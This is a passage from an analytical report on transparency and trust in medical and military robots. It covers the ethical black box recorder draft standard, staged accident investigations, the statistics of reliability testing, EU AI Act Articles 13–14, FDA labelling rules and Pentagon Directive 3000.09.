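In 2017 Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder. They called it an "ethical black box" because they considered it irresponsible to deploy a robot without one among people. In Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2*, Winfield argues that operating an autonomous system without a recorder should be illegal.

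Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published a first draft of an open standard for the recorder. It covers robots designed to interact with people, but much of it could apply to military and surgical robots too. The recorder can store:

- the position that the robot commanded for each motor, and the position the motor actually reached;
- readings from touch, distance, motion and temperature sensors, and the battery level;
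- camera pictures and sound;
- users' commands and the robot's replies;
- a code for each decision, with an optional reason such as "obstacle detected".

The draft suggests saving motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, and a picture every ten seconds or less often. The recorder logs commands when they happen. Every record has a date and a time in milliseconds from the recorder's clock, plus the time on the robot's clock in case the two differ.

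These intervals may suit a slow robot in a living room, but they are too long for most of the machines in earlier sections. The first Therac-25 overdose at Tyler took less than a second, so it could have started and ended between two records. The F-22 that dived towards the ocean was losing about 1,570 feet every two seconds when its collision-avoidance software took over. SRT-H chooses a task every three seconds, so a recorder that saved a picture every ten seconds would miss most of the images SRT-H based its choices on.

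Recording more often fills the memory faster. The draft's example picture takes up 307,200 bytes, so saving one every ten seconds uses about 2.7 gigabytes a day, and saving 30 a second uses almost 800. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites its oldest records, so a 64-gigabyte memory would hold 24 days of pictures at the slower rate and less than two hours at the faster one. Even 24 days would have been too short at Yakima, where the hospital took more than a year to recognise an injury as an overdose. A recorder for medical robots would need to copy its records of each treatment to permanent storage.

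Under the draft, data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot. Each record ends with a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, which reveals accidental damage. But the checksum is not cryptographic, so anyone who alters a record can calculate a new checksum to match. To detect tampering, the recorder would need to sign its records with a secret key. The draft also doesn't cover hardware, so it doesn't require the recorder to survive a fire or a crash.

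Almost all the operational data in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) is optional, including sensor readings, decisions and the reasons for them. A record with little more than the time and a checksum would meet the draft's requirements. Winfield calls this version incomplete and invites comments.

### Three staged accidents

A recorder improves safety only if people use it to investigate accidents, as bidt's *Responsible robotics* points out. RoboTIPS, the research project behind the draft, therefore staged three investigations with volunteers.

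In the first, an elderly person lay injured on the kitchen floor while a care robot wandered about and had not called for help. Two investigators examined the scene and the robot's log, and interviewed the injured person, a neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the house manager. The team ran a pilot in April 2022 and the full event that July with different investigators. Both pairs correctly identified the robot's role. Winfield notes that the witnesses in the pilot were not always reliable, so the investigators could check the witnesses' accounts against the log.

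The second investigation, in June 2023, concerned a girl who had become dependent on a robotic dog. A software virus had changed the dog's behaviour, and the investigators used the log and the witnesses' accounts to find the cause. The team did not act out the harm to the girl.

The third was less straightforward. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes two incidents in a warehouse. Paul, who wore a powered suit for lifting boxes, scuffled with his co-worker Mike, who fell and hurt his back. Paul then went back to work alone, and a box fell on his face. He said the suit had stopped responding.

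The suit's recorder saved 12 values once a second. They covered the muscle sensors on Paul's upper arms, the resulting commands to the motors, and the position, force and temperature at each elbow. On the day, an unplanned fault kept the muscle-sensor data out of the log.

The investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike or Mike had tripped. The log showed no arm movement by the suit during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul had not pushed him, but without the muscle data they had little confidence in this. Even a complete log might not have settled the question, because a shove can take less than a second and a push with straight arms might not move the elbows.

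They were much more confident about the second incident, because every value in the log had dropped to zero when the box fell. They correctly concluded that the suit had lost power, because the organisers had switched it off. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence", but they recommend adding a regular "heartbeat" record, because a row of zeros could mean that either the robot or the recorder had failed. Paul's testimony helped here, but an unconscious patient or a dead soldier could not have testified.

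The investigators also found the log hard to read. They wanted software to plot trends or replay events, which is what level 5 of IEEE 7001 requires. They thought they should have read the log before interviewing the witnesses, to ask better questions. But they warned that a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened.

These trials show that people who were not involved in a scenario can use such a log, but not how often they would succeed after real accidents. The recorder's developers also designed the scenarios. Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation, had earlier co-written *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) with some of the developers.

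### How many tests a reliability claim needs

Certifiers have to judge a robot before there are any accidents to investigate. If a maker states that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, certifiers need to know how many tests would support that figure.

Suppose the robot fails with probability *p* on each task, independently. The chance that it completes *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

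(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The result is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The same calculation produced the limit given earlier of one failure in about 560 for Auto GCAS's 1,670 clean pull-ups. For very small numbers of tests, the shortcut overestimates the bound. It gives 37.5% for SRT-H's eight successes, while the exact figure is 31%.

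| Claim: the robot fails less than | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 tasks | 300 | 470 |
| Once in 1,000 tasks | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Once in 5,000 tasks | 15,000 | 24,000 |

The last row matches the hypothetical medicine robot in the first section, which picks the right tablet 9,998 times in 10,000. A hospital could run 15,000 tablet tests in a few weeks, but nobody is likely to test a surgical robot on 15,000 animals.

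A good robot can also fail such a test by chance. If its true failure rate is one in 10,000, a tenth of the claimed one in 1,000, it still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 tests. The maker should then run more tests and report all of them, including the first series. If the maker starts again and reports only a series without failures, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The tests must also match the conditions of use. Suppose the medicine robot passes 3,000 tests, 300 of them in dim light. Only those 300 count for a night ward, and they support a claim of at most one failure in 100. To claim at most one in 1,000 in both bright and dim light, the maker needs the robot to pass about 3,000 tests in each, without a failure.

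Repeating the same test adds little evidence. If a maker runs each of 30 scenes 100 times, and the robot does nearly the same thing each time a scene is repeated, the 3,000 tests may be worth little more than 30. The upper bound is then about 10%. AECL's 2,700 hours of Therac-25 use had a similar weakness, because they included little or none of the fast editing that triggered the fault.

### What an update does to the evidence

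Test results apply only to the software version that the maker tested. If a robot passes 3,000 tests and the maker then changes its controller, the test count restarts at zero. After 100 clean tests of the new version, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3%, but a maker that added the old and new tests together would still advertise a bound below 0.1%.

Some of the old evidence may still apply if the maker can show that the change could not affect the robot's movements, for example because it only changed the colours on a screen. This is much harder to show for a learned policy, because further training can change numbers throughout the network. In the Seoul team's simulations, a change in training made a policy slightly more accurate on average but far more dangerous.

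A maker that updates its robot every month would need 100 failure-free tests a day to support the claim of one failure in 1,000 for each version. It can reduce this work by feeding recorded camera images to the new version and looking for decisions that differ from the old version's. But once the new version chooses a different movement, the recorded images no longer show what the robot would have seen next. The maker therefore still has to test the new version, though this comparison can show where to test.

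Redfield, Mullins and colleagues (2026) report in *Verification of Autonomous Systems* that P2817, a separate IEEE guide to verifying autonomous systems, is nearing completion after six years. It covers recommended practices and open problems at every stage of a system's life.

Investigators also need to know which software version was running at the time of an accident. The draft recorder standard has an optional field for the robot's version, but it keeps only one copy of this information. A log that spans an update might not show which version made which decision. Adding the software version to every record would be a simple fix.

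### Security, privacy and secrets

Winfield and colleagues accept that transparency conflicts with security, because secrecy is often the first line of defence. But they argue that makers can disclose how they protect information without disclosing the information itself. For instance, a hospital could let an auditor confirm that patient records are encrypted. They also recommend following existing information-security standards and using a risk assessment to decide how much to disclose.

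Hospitals have practical experience protecting patient privacy in recordings. The OR Black Box is a commercial system that records video, sound and patient data during operations. *Implementing structured team debriefing using a Black Box in the operating room* describes how an Amsterdam hospital used it. The patient consented beforehand and lay fully draped during recording. The system removed personal identifiers, encrypted the data and sent it over a secure connection to a contractor in Canada. After an injury, however, an investigator has to match the recording to the patient, so the hospital would need to keep a separate record of which recording belongs to which patient.

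Staff may also object. *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room*, a survey in France, describes "a culture of secrecy" about what goes wrong during operations, which limits what hospitals can learn.

The separate scales in IEEE 7001 partly resolve the conflict between transparency and trade secrets, because a maker can show its source code to a certifier under a confidentiality agreement without giving it to users or competitors. AECL, which refused to let users see the Therac-25's code, could have done this. But Winikoff and colleagues warn that developers may be reluctant to answer questions that could expose a weakness, so certifiers shouldn't depend on interviews alone.

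The draft recorder standard doesn't address the risk that an enemy captures a robot and reads its log, since it covers social robots and doesn't require encryption. The robot could use a common technique, encrypting each record with a public key while the private key needed to read the records stays at the base. The enemy then couldn't read the log. Encryption would not protect the robot's software, or keep secret that a bomb-search robot misses plastic-cased charges. Crews and certifiers need that kind of information, but the army has good reason not to publish it.

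### Adoption by 2026

IEEE (2021) lists the standard as active and offers it for free. According to IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the organisation also runs a certification programme that covers transparency. IEEE (2022) has published the criteria, which have up to three levels of their own. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), which classifies the information that people may need about an AI system, became a European standard in November 2025.

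It is much less clear how many makers use IEEE 7001. Schor and colleagues interviewed 22 designers in late 2021, before the standard came out, and found that 18 used no standards when designing the parts of a system that users see. The interviews therefore show only how unfamiliar designers were with standards in general. *Towards Transparent Ethical AI* (2025) still finds that many robotic systems lack adequate transparency.

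The ethical black box remains mainly a research project, with model recorders for a few small robots and the exoskeleton. Recorders for operating rooms are already used in hospitals. *Surgical data science* reports that hospitals have used the OR Black Box in Canada since 2014, in Europe since 2017 and in the United States since 2019. *The OR black box in urology* reports that the system documented a median of 20 errors per operation in its first year of use, and that most routine surgery still has no systematic monitoring of this kind. The system records what happens in the room, which corresponds roughly to level 1 for investigators. If a surgical robot made a wrong decision, the video could show the cut, but investigators would need the robot's own log to learn what it had sensed and which task it had chosen.

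## What military and medical rules require to be disclosed

IEEE 7001 is a voluntary standard, though a hospital or an army can insist on it when buying a robot. Otherwise, makers have to disclose only what the law or a government department requires. For medical robots, the main rules are the European Union's AI Act and medical device law, and the US device law that the FDA enforces. For American weapons, the main rules are in a Pentagon directive.

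All these rules require someone to describe what the machine can do. Their requirements for telling users how often it fails are weaker, and they rarely require anyone to check whether users trust it the right amount.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an independent body must assess the device before it is sold. A surgical robot that runs a learned policy would almost certainly qualify.

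Article 13 requires the maker to give instructions to the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. Among other things, the instructions must cover:

- the system's intended purpose, capabilities and limitations;
- the accuracy that the maker measured and that the hospital can expect, and any known circumstances that could change it;
- foreseeable uses and misuses that could endanger health;
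- where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people, and what input data it needs;
- the arrangements for human oversight, and how to collect and read the system's logs.

The second item comes close to what the search robot's operator needed to know about smoke, but it leaves the maker some discretion over what to report. Suppose a medicine robot picks the wrong tablet 2 times in 10,000 when the cartridge label is clean and 100 times in 10,000 when the label is worn. If 1% of the labels in the maker's tests were worn, the overall accuracy was 99.97%. The maker could print that figure and add that worn labels may reduce accuracy. Article 13 does not expressly require a separate figure for worn labels, so a nurse might never learn that they make a mistake 50 times as likely.

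Article 14 covers the people who oversee the system while it runs. The maker must design the system so that they can, as far as is appropriate:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override what it has done;
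- bring it to a safe stop.

Article 14's item on automation bias covers only overtrust. It doesn't mention undertrust, such as a surgeon ignoring a warning from a system that is nearly always right, although undertrust was the greater danger with the F-16's collision-avoidance system. Awareness of the risk may also achieve little. Most people in Georgia Tech's staged fire said they had noticed the guide robot's earlier mistake, but they still followed it.

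Neither article gives the patient a right to information. The instructions go to the hospital, so a patient learns the robot's accuracy only if the hospital discloses it.

### How the Act fits with medical device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires instructions that describe a device's performance and remaining risks, including what to tell patients about those risks. It also bans labels and advertisements that could mislead users or patients about what a device does or how safe it is. The AI Act adds requirements about problems more typical of AI, such as behaviour that is hard to predict or accuracy that drops with unfamiliar data. Manufacturers can put both sets of information in the same documents.

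In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act to delay its requirements for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm COBALT). The requirements will now apply from 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI), one year after the original deadline of 2 August 2027 (*AI Act update*, by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the Future of Life Institute, 2026). The EU delayed the requirements mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

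Articles 13 and 14 may also change for medical devices before they apply. The amendment lets the European Commission limit specific requirements where product law already gives equal or better protection, provided the limits don't reduce the overall level of protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. If it decided that the existing rules on instructions were equivalent to Article 13, a maker might not have to meet all of that article.

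Machinery has already moved to a different part of the Act, under which the Commission will write the AI requirements into the machinery rules. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to the same part, in a separate reform of device law.

Older models can remain exempt from the new requirements for years. A maker that lawfully sells one unit of a surgical robot before August 2028 can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the requirements. A hospital could therefore buy a newly built robot in 2032 with no Article 13 instructions, although device law would still require a manual. The exemption ends if the maker significantly changes the design, which gives makers a reason to put off such changes, including some that would make the robot safer.

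The amendment also changed the definition of a safety component. Under the new definition, a function that only assists the user or adds convenience is not a safety function. But the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers health, so calling a navigation aid like TruDi "user assistance" would not be enough to exempt it.

Training requirements became weaker. Organisations that make or use AI previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood it well enough. They now have to "support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. For high-risk systems, a separate article still requires the hospital to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

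### What the FDA requires and what it recommends

US law has no equivalent of Articles 13 and 14 for medical devices, but it does prohibit false or misleading labelling. Labelling includes the manual, and it can be misleading if it leaves out important facts. For devices that only a doctor may use or prescribe, FDA regulations require the labelling to give the hazards and precautions a practitioner needs to know to use the device safely.

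The FDA has written more detailed binding rules for some types of device. One covers software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. The software's labelling must describe situations in which it may fail or perform below its expected level, such as when image quality is poor. The labelling must also summarise the tests and break down the results by factors that could affect them, such as disease stage and imaging equipment, which lets a radiologist see differences that a single average would hide. The rule does not cover surgical robots.

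For AI-enabled devices in general, the FDA's fullest advice on labelling is a draft guidance from January 2025. It recommends that makers explain:

- that the device uses AI, and what the AI does;
- what information goes into the model and what comes out;
- how the maker tested the device, and how it performed, including for different groups of patients;
- known risks and limitations;
- how the maker will monitor performance and handle updates.

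The draft includes an example of a "model card", a short summary of this information in a standard layout. The FDA's current summaries don't always show whether it assessed an advertised feature, but surgeons could check this if makers published such cards.

FDA guidance, whether draft or final, does not bind makers, who can use another approach if it satisfies the law. A maker that ignores the guidance risks questions and delays when the FDA reviews its device. But a surgeon cannot assume that every AI-enabled robot comes with the information the guidance lists.

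A binding law partly covers updates. Since late 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so the maker does not need a new approval for each change. The FDA can require the plan to include labelling needed to use the device safely as it changes. Such labelling could help keep a surgeon's mental model up to date when a maker retrains a learned policy.

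Under another US law, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on disclosure. Software that advises doctors can be exempt from FDA regulation if, among other conditions, doctors can review the basis for its advice themselves and so need not rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images or signals don't qualify, so the exemption doesn't cover a robot that steers by camera. The exemption is based on the assumption that doctors who can see the reasons for advice will use their own judgement, but participants in the Kox experiment kept trusting a robot that had explained a bad plan.

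### What Directive 3000.09 requires for weapons

The AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as weapons. A maker that sells the same robot to civilian hospitals and to an army still has to comply.

In the United States, the main rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is department policy rather than a law passed by Congress, so the department can change it. It binds the armed services and the rest of the department.

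The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Pentagon official said the directive keeps a human "in the loop". That phrase does not appear in the directive, and its definition of an autonomous weapon allows the weapon to fire without a human decision on each target.

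The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand. It must make clear which actions the operator must take and which the weapon will take by itself, give "transparent feedback on system status", and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. "Relevant personnel" must also be able to audit and explain the weapon's technologies and data sources.

The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do. They must also review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the system's autonomy "under realistic operational conditions". Patriot crews in 2003 had not been trained on the misclassifications that testers had already found.

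Before a weapon enters use, the services must test it realistically, including against an enemy that adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. They must also test later changes to make sure important safety features still work. The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" rather than a specific level of reliability, and makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

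Testers must show that the department can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in an unintended way. A quick correction may save lives, but after it, as after any other update, the earlier test results may no longer be good evidence of the weapon's reliability.

### Senior review and its exceptions

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. In the second review, the officials must verify that the interface and training "have been demonstrated" to let operators exercise judgement. This is stricter than requiring a manual, because someone has to show that the interface and training work.

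The directive has several gaps:

- Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks do not need the senior review if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. This would probably exempt a missile-defence system like Patriot, although the rules on interfaces, training and testing would still apply.
- The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.
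- The directive excludes unarmed platforms. A robot that searches a road for bombs can get soldiers killed by missing one, but the directive sets no requirements for what its operator must know.
- It does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out.

Outsiders learn little from the reviews. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Human Rights Watch wants the reviews to be transparent and the waivers limited. The defence act for 2026 has since required the department to tell the congressional defence committees about a waiver within 30 days, according to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. The notice must describe the weapon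 and give the waiver's reason and duration, but part of the notice can be classified.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline has since passed, so a newer text may have replaced the 2023 version described here.

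The memorandum's main aim is to speed up the military's use of AI, but some of its provisions could help with calibration. It defines reliability as the ability to perform as required "under given conditions", which makes the conditions part of any claim that a system is reliable. It also orders standard testing methods and a training curriculum on AI's capabilities and limitations. Contracts or other measures must prevent companies from making major changes to a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help the department track which version its test results apply to. However, the memorandum does not define transparency or specify what an operator's screen should show.

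Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary a week later, concerned that a fast revision could shorten testing or make it harder for commanders and operators to use their own judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians. Shorter testing would also leave operators with less evidence about when to trust a weapon, even if the rules on interfaces stayed the same.

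Others want the directive to cover more. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that people still apply the term "autonomous weapon" mainly to drones and missiles, although the software that directs them may soon choose the targets. It recommends that the definition explicitly include that software. The people who supervise the software would then clearly be entitled to an understandable interface and to training on its limitations. The paper strongly favours faster adoption of autonomy but also calls for systematic study of where these systems fail.

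Congress may add its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports on one set of proposals from July 2026.

### Carnegie Mellon's guidebook for evaluators

The directive requires training and tests but does not explain how to tell whether an operator's trust is calibrated. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has a centre for this problem, the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. In 2025 it published a guidebook for people who develop and test autonomous weapons that use machine learning. The guidebook advises evaluators to consider both the weapon's reliability and its operators' trust, but it does not bind the department.

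Evaluators need both measurements for the same conditions, so for the search robot they would take both in clear air and again in smoke. They would also need to record what operators did, since how much operators trust a robot can differ from how much they rely on it.

### The rules and the six inspection items

The table compares the rules with the six inspection items. The EU column shows the requirements due in August 2028, and the directive column shows the 2023 text.

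| Inspection item | EU AI Act | US device law and FDA guidance | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Instructions must give capabilities and limitations | Binding: information for safe use. Recommended: what the AI does | Training must cover capabilities and limitations |
| Goals | Instructions must give the intended purpose; no explicit rule on displaying the current goal | Binding: intended use; no general rule on the current goal | The interface must show which actions the weapon will take |
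| Progress towards goals | Overseers must be able to monitor operation | No general rule | The interface must give feedback on system status |
| Sensory inputs | Instructions must describe the input data, where appropriate | Recommended: a description of the inputs | Relevant personnel must be able to audit data sources |
| Reliability | Instructions must give expected accuracy and what could change it | Binding for some device types; otherwise recommended | Testers must assess it; no rule that operators receive a figure |
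| Unexpected events | The system must log events, and overseers must be able to notice anomalies | Binding: makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA | Testers must look for unexpected behaviour; no explicit rule requiring an event recorder |

The medical rules require more disclosure about what a device can do in general, which a manual can explain, than about what it is doing now. The directive has clearer rules for the live display, perhaps because its drafters had in mind an operator who might have to stop a weapon in seconds. But a weapon could pass the directive's review without anyone telling the crew its error rate, even if that rate had been measured well, as long as the training described the weapon's limitations in words.

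None of the rules requires telling users how likely the answer on the screen is to be correct under present conditions, which is the information that users of identification aids found most useful. Article 13 comes closest, but the figures it requires are in the instructions, and the hospital has to work out which of them apply to the patient being treated.

### Does disclosure calibrate trust?

Required information can change trust without making it more accurate. Jantzen, Philipp and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Trust Me, I'm Transparent*, which reports an online experiment with 335 people by Aalen University and Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. Participants took the role of an operator or an end user and read about higher- or lower-risk AI systems. A structured transparency interface then gave them "global" explanations, which describe how a system works as a whole rather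 than why it produced a particular output. The instructions required by Article 13 contain mostly this kind of information.

The interface raised competence ratings in every condition. Operators' trust also rose, and the competence ratings accounted for the whole increase. End users' trust did not change, and both groups were hardly more willing to accept the systems.

If the same result held in real hospitals, disclosure would affect surgeons' trust more than patients'. That might be reasonable, since surgeons can act on the details and patients mostly can't. But the participants judged written scenarios, and people who had worked with a robot for months might react differently.

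The experiment also can't show whether the operators' extra trust was deserved. Suppose an operator expects two systems to be right 80% of the time, but one is right 95% of the time and the other 70%. The operator undertrusts the first by 15 points and overtrusts the second by 10. If an interface raises both expectations to 88%, the gaps become 7 and 18 points. The average gap is still 12.5 points, so the interface has increased trust without improving calibration, and has worsened the overtrust, which is the more dangerous error.

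To find out whether a disclosure helps, testers would have to watch what people do with it. In an invented example, a surgeon sees 100 suggestions from a navigation system, 80 of them right and 20 wrong.

| What the surgeon has read | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 12 | 68 |
| Instructions that mainly reassure | 72 | 16 | 76 |
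| Instructions that explain when the system fails | 72 | 6 | 86 |

The reassuring instructions increase the number of correct decisions, so a maker could present them as a success. But the surgeon also accepts four more wrong suggestions, and near an artery those could matter more than the 12 additional right suggestions the surgeon accepts. The statements in both sets of instructions could be accurate, so an inspector who checked only the documents might approve either set.

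Documents are still worth requiring. A maker has to measure a device's accuracy to state it honestly, and certifiers can then check the written figure and investigators can compare it with what happened. AECL would have found it much harder to claim that the Therac-25 had become 100,000 times safer if the company had needed to show test results for the whole machine. Some disclosures also improve users' judgement, as the estimated success rates did in the study by Sheidlower and colleagues.

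Two existing procedures could test for calibration with fairly small changes. The Pentagon's senior review already requires a demonstration that operators can exercise judgement, and officials could also ask how often operators accept the weapon's correct and incorrect identifications. For many devices, the FDA expects usability testing in which representative users carry out important tasks. Makers could add trials in which the device is wrong and the user has enough information to notice.

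These tests would need more people than usual. FDA guidance suggests at least 15 from each group of users, which is often enough to reveal a confusing button. If all 15 rejected a wrong suggestion, the share of users who would accept it could still be as high as 18%. To support a claim that fewer than one user in 20 would accept it, about 60 people would have to take the test and all reject the suggestion.
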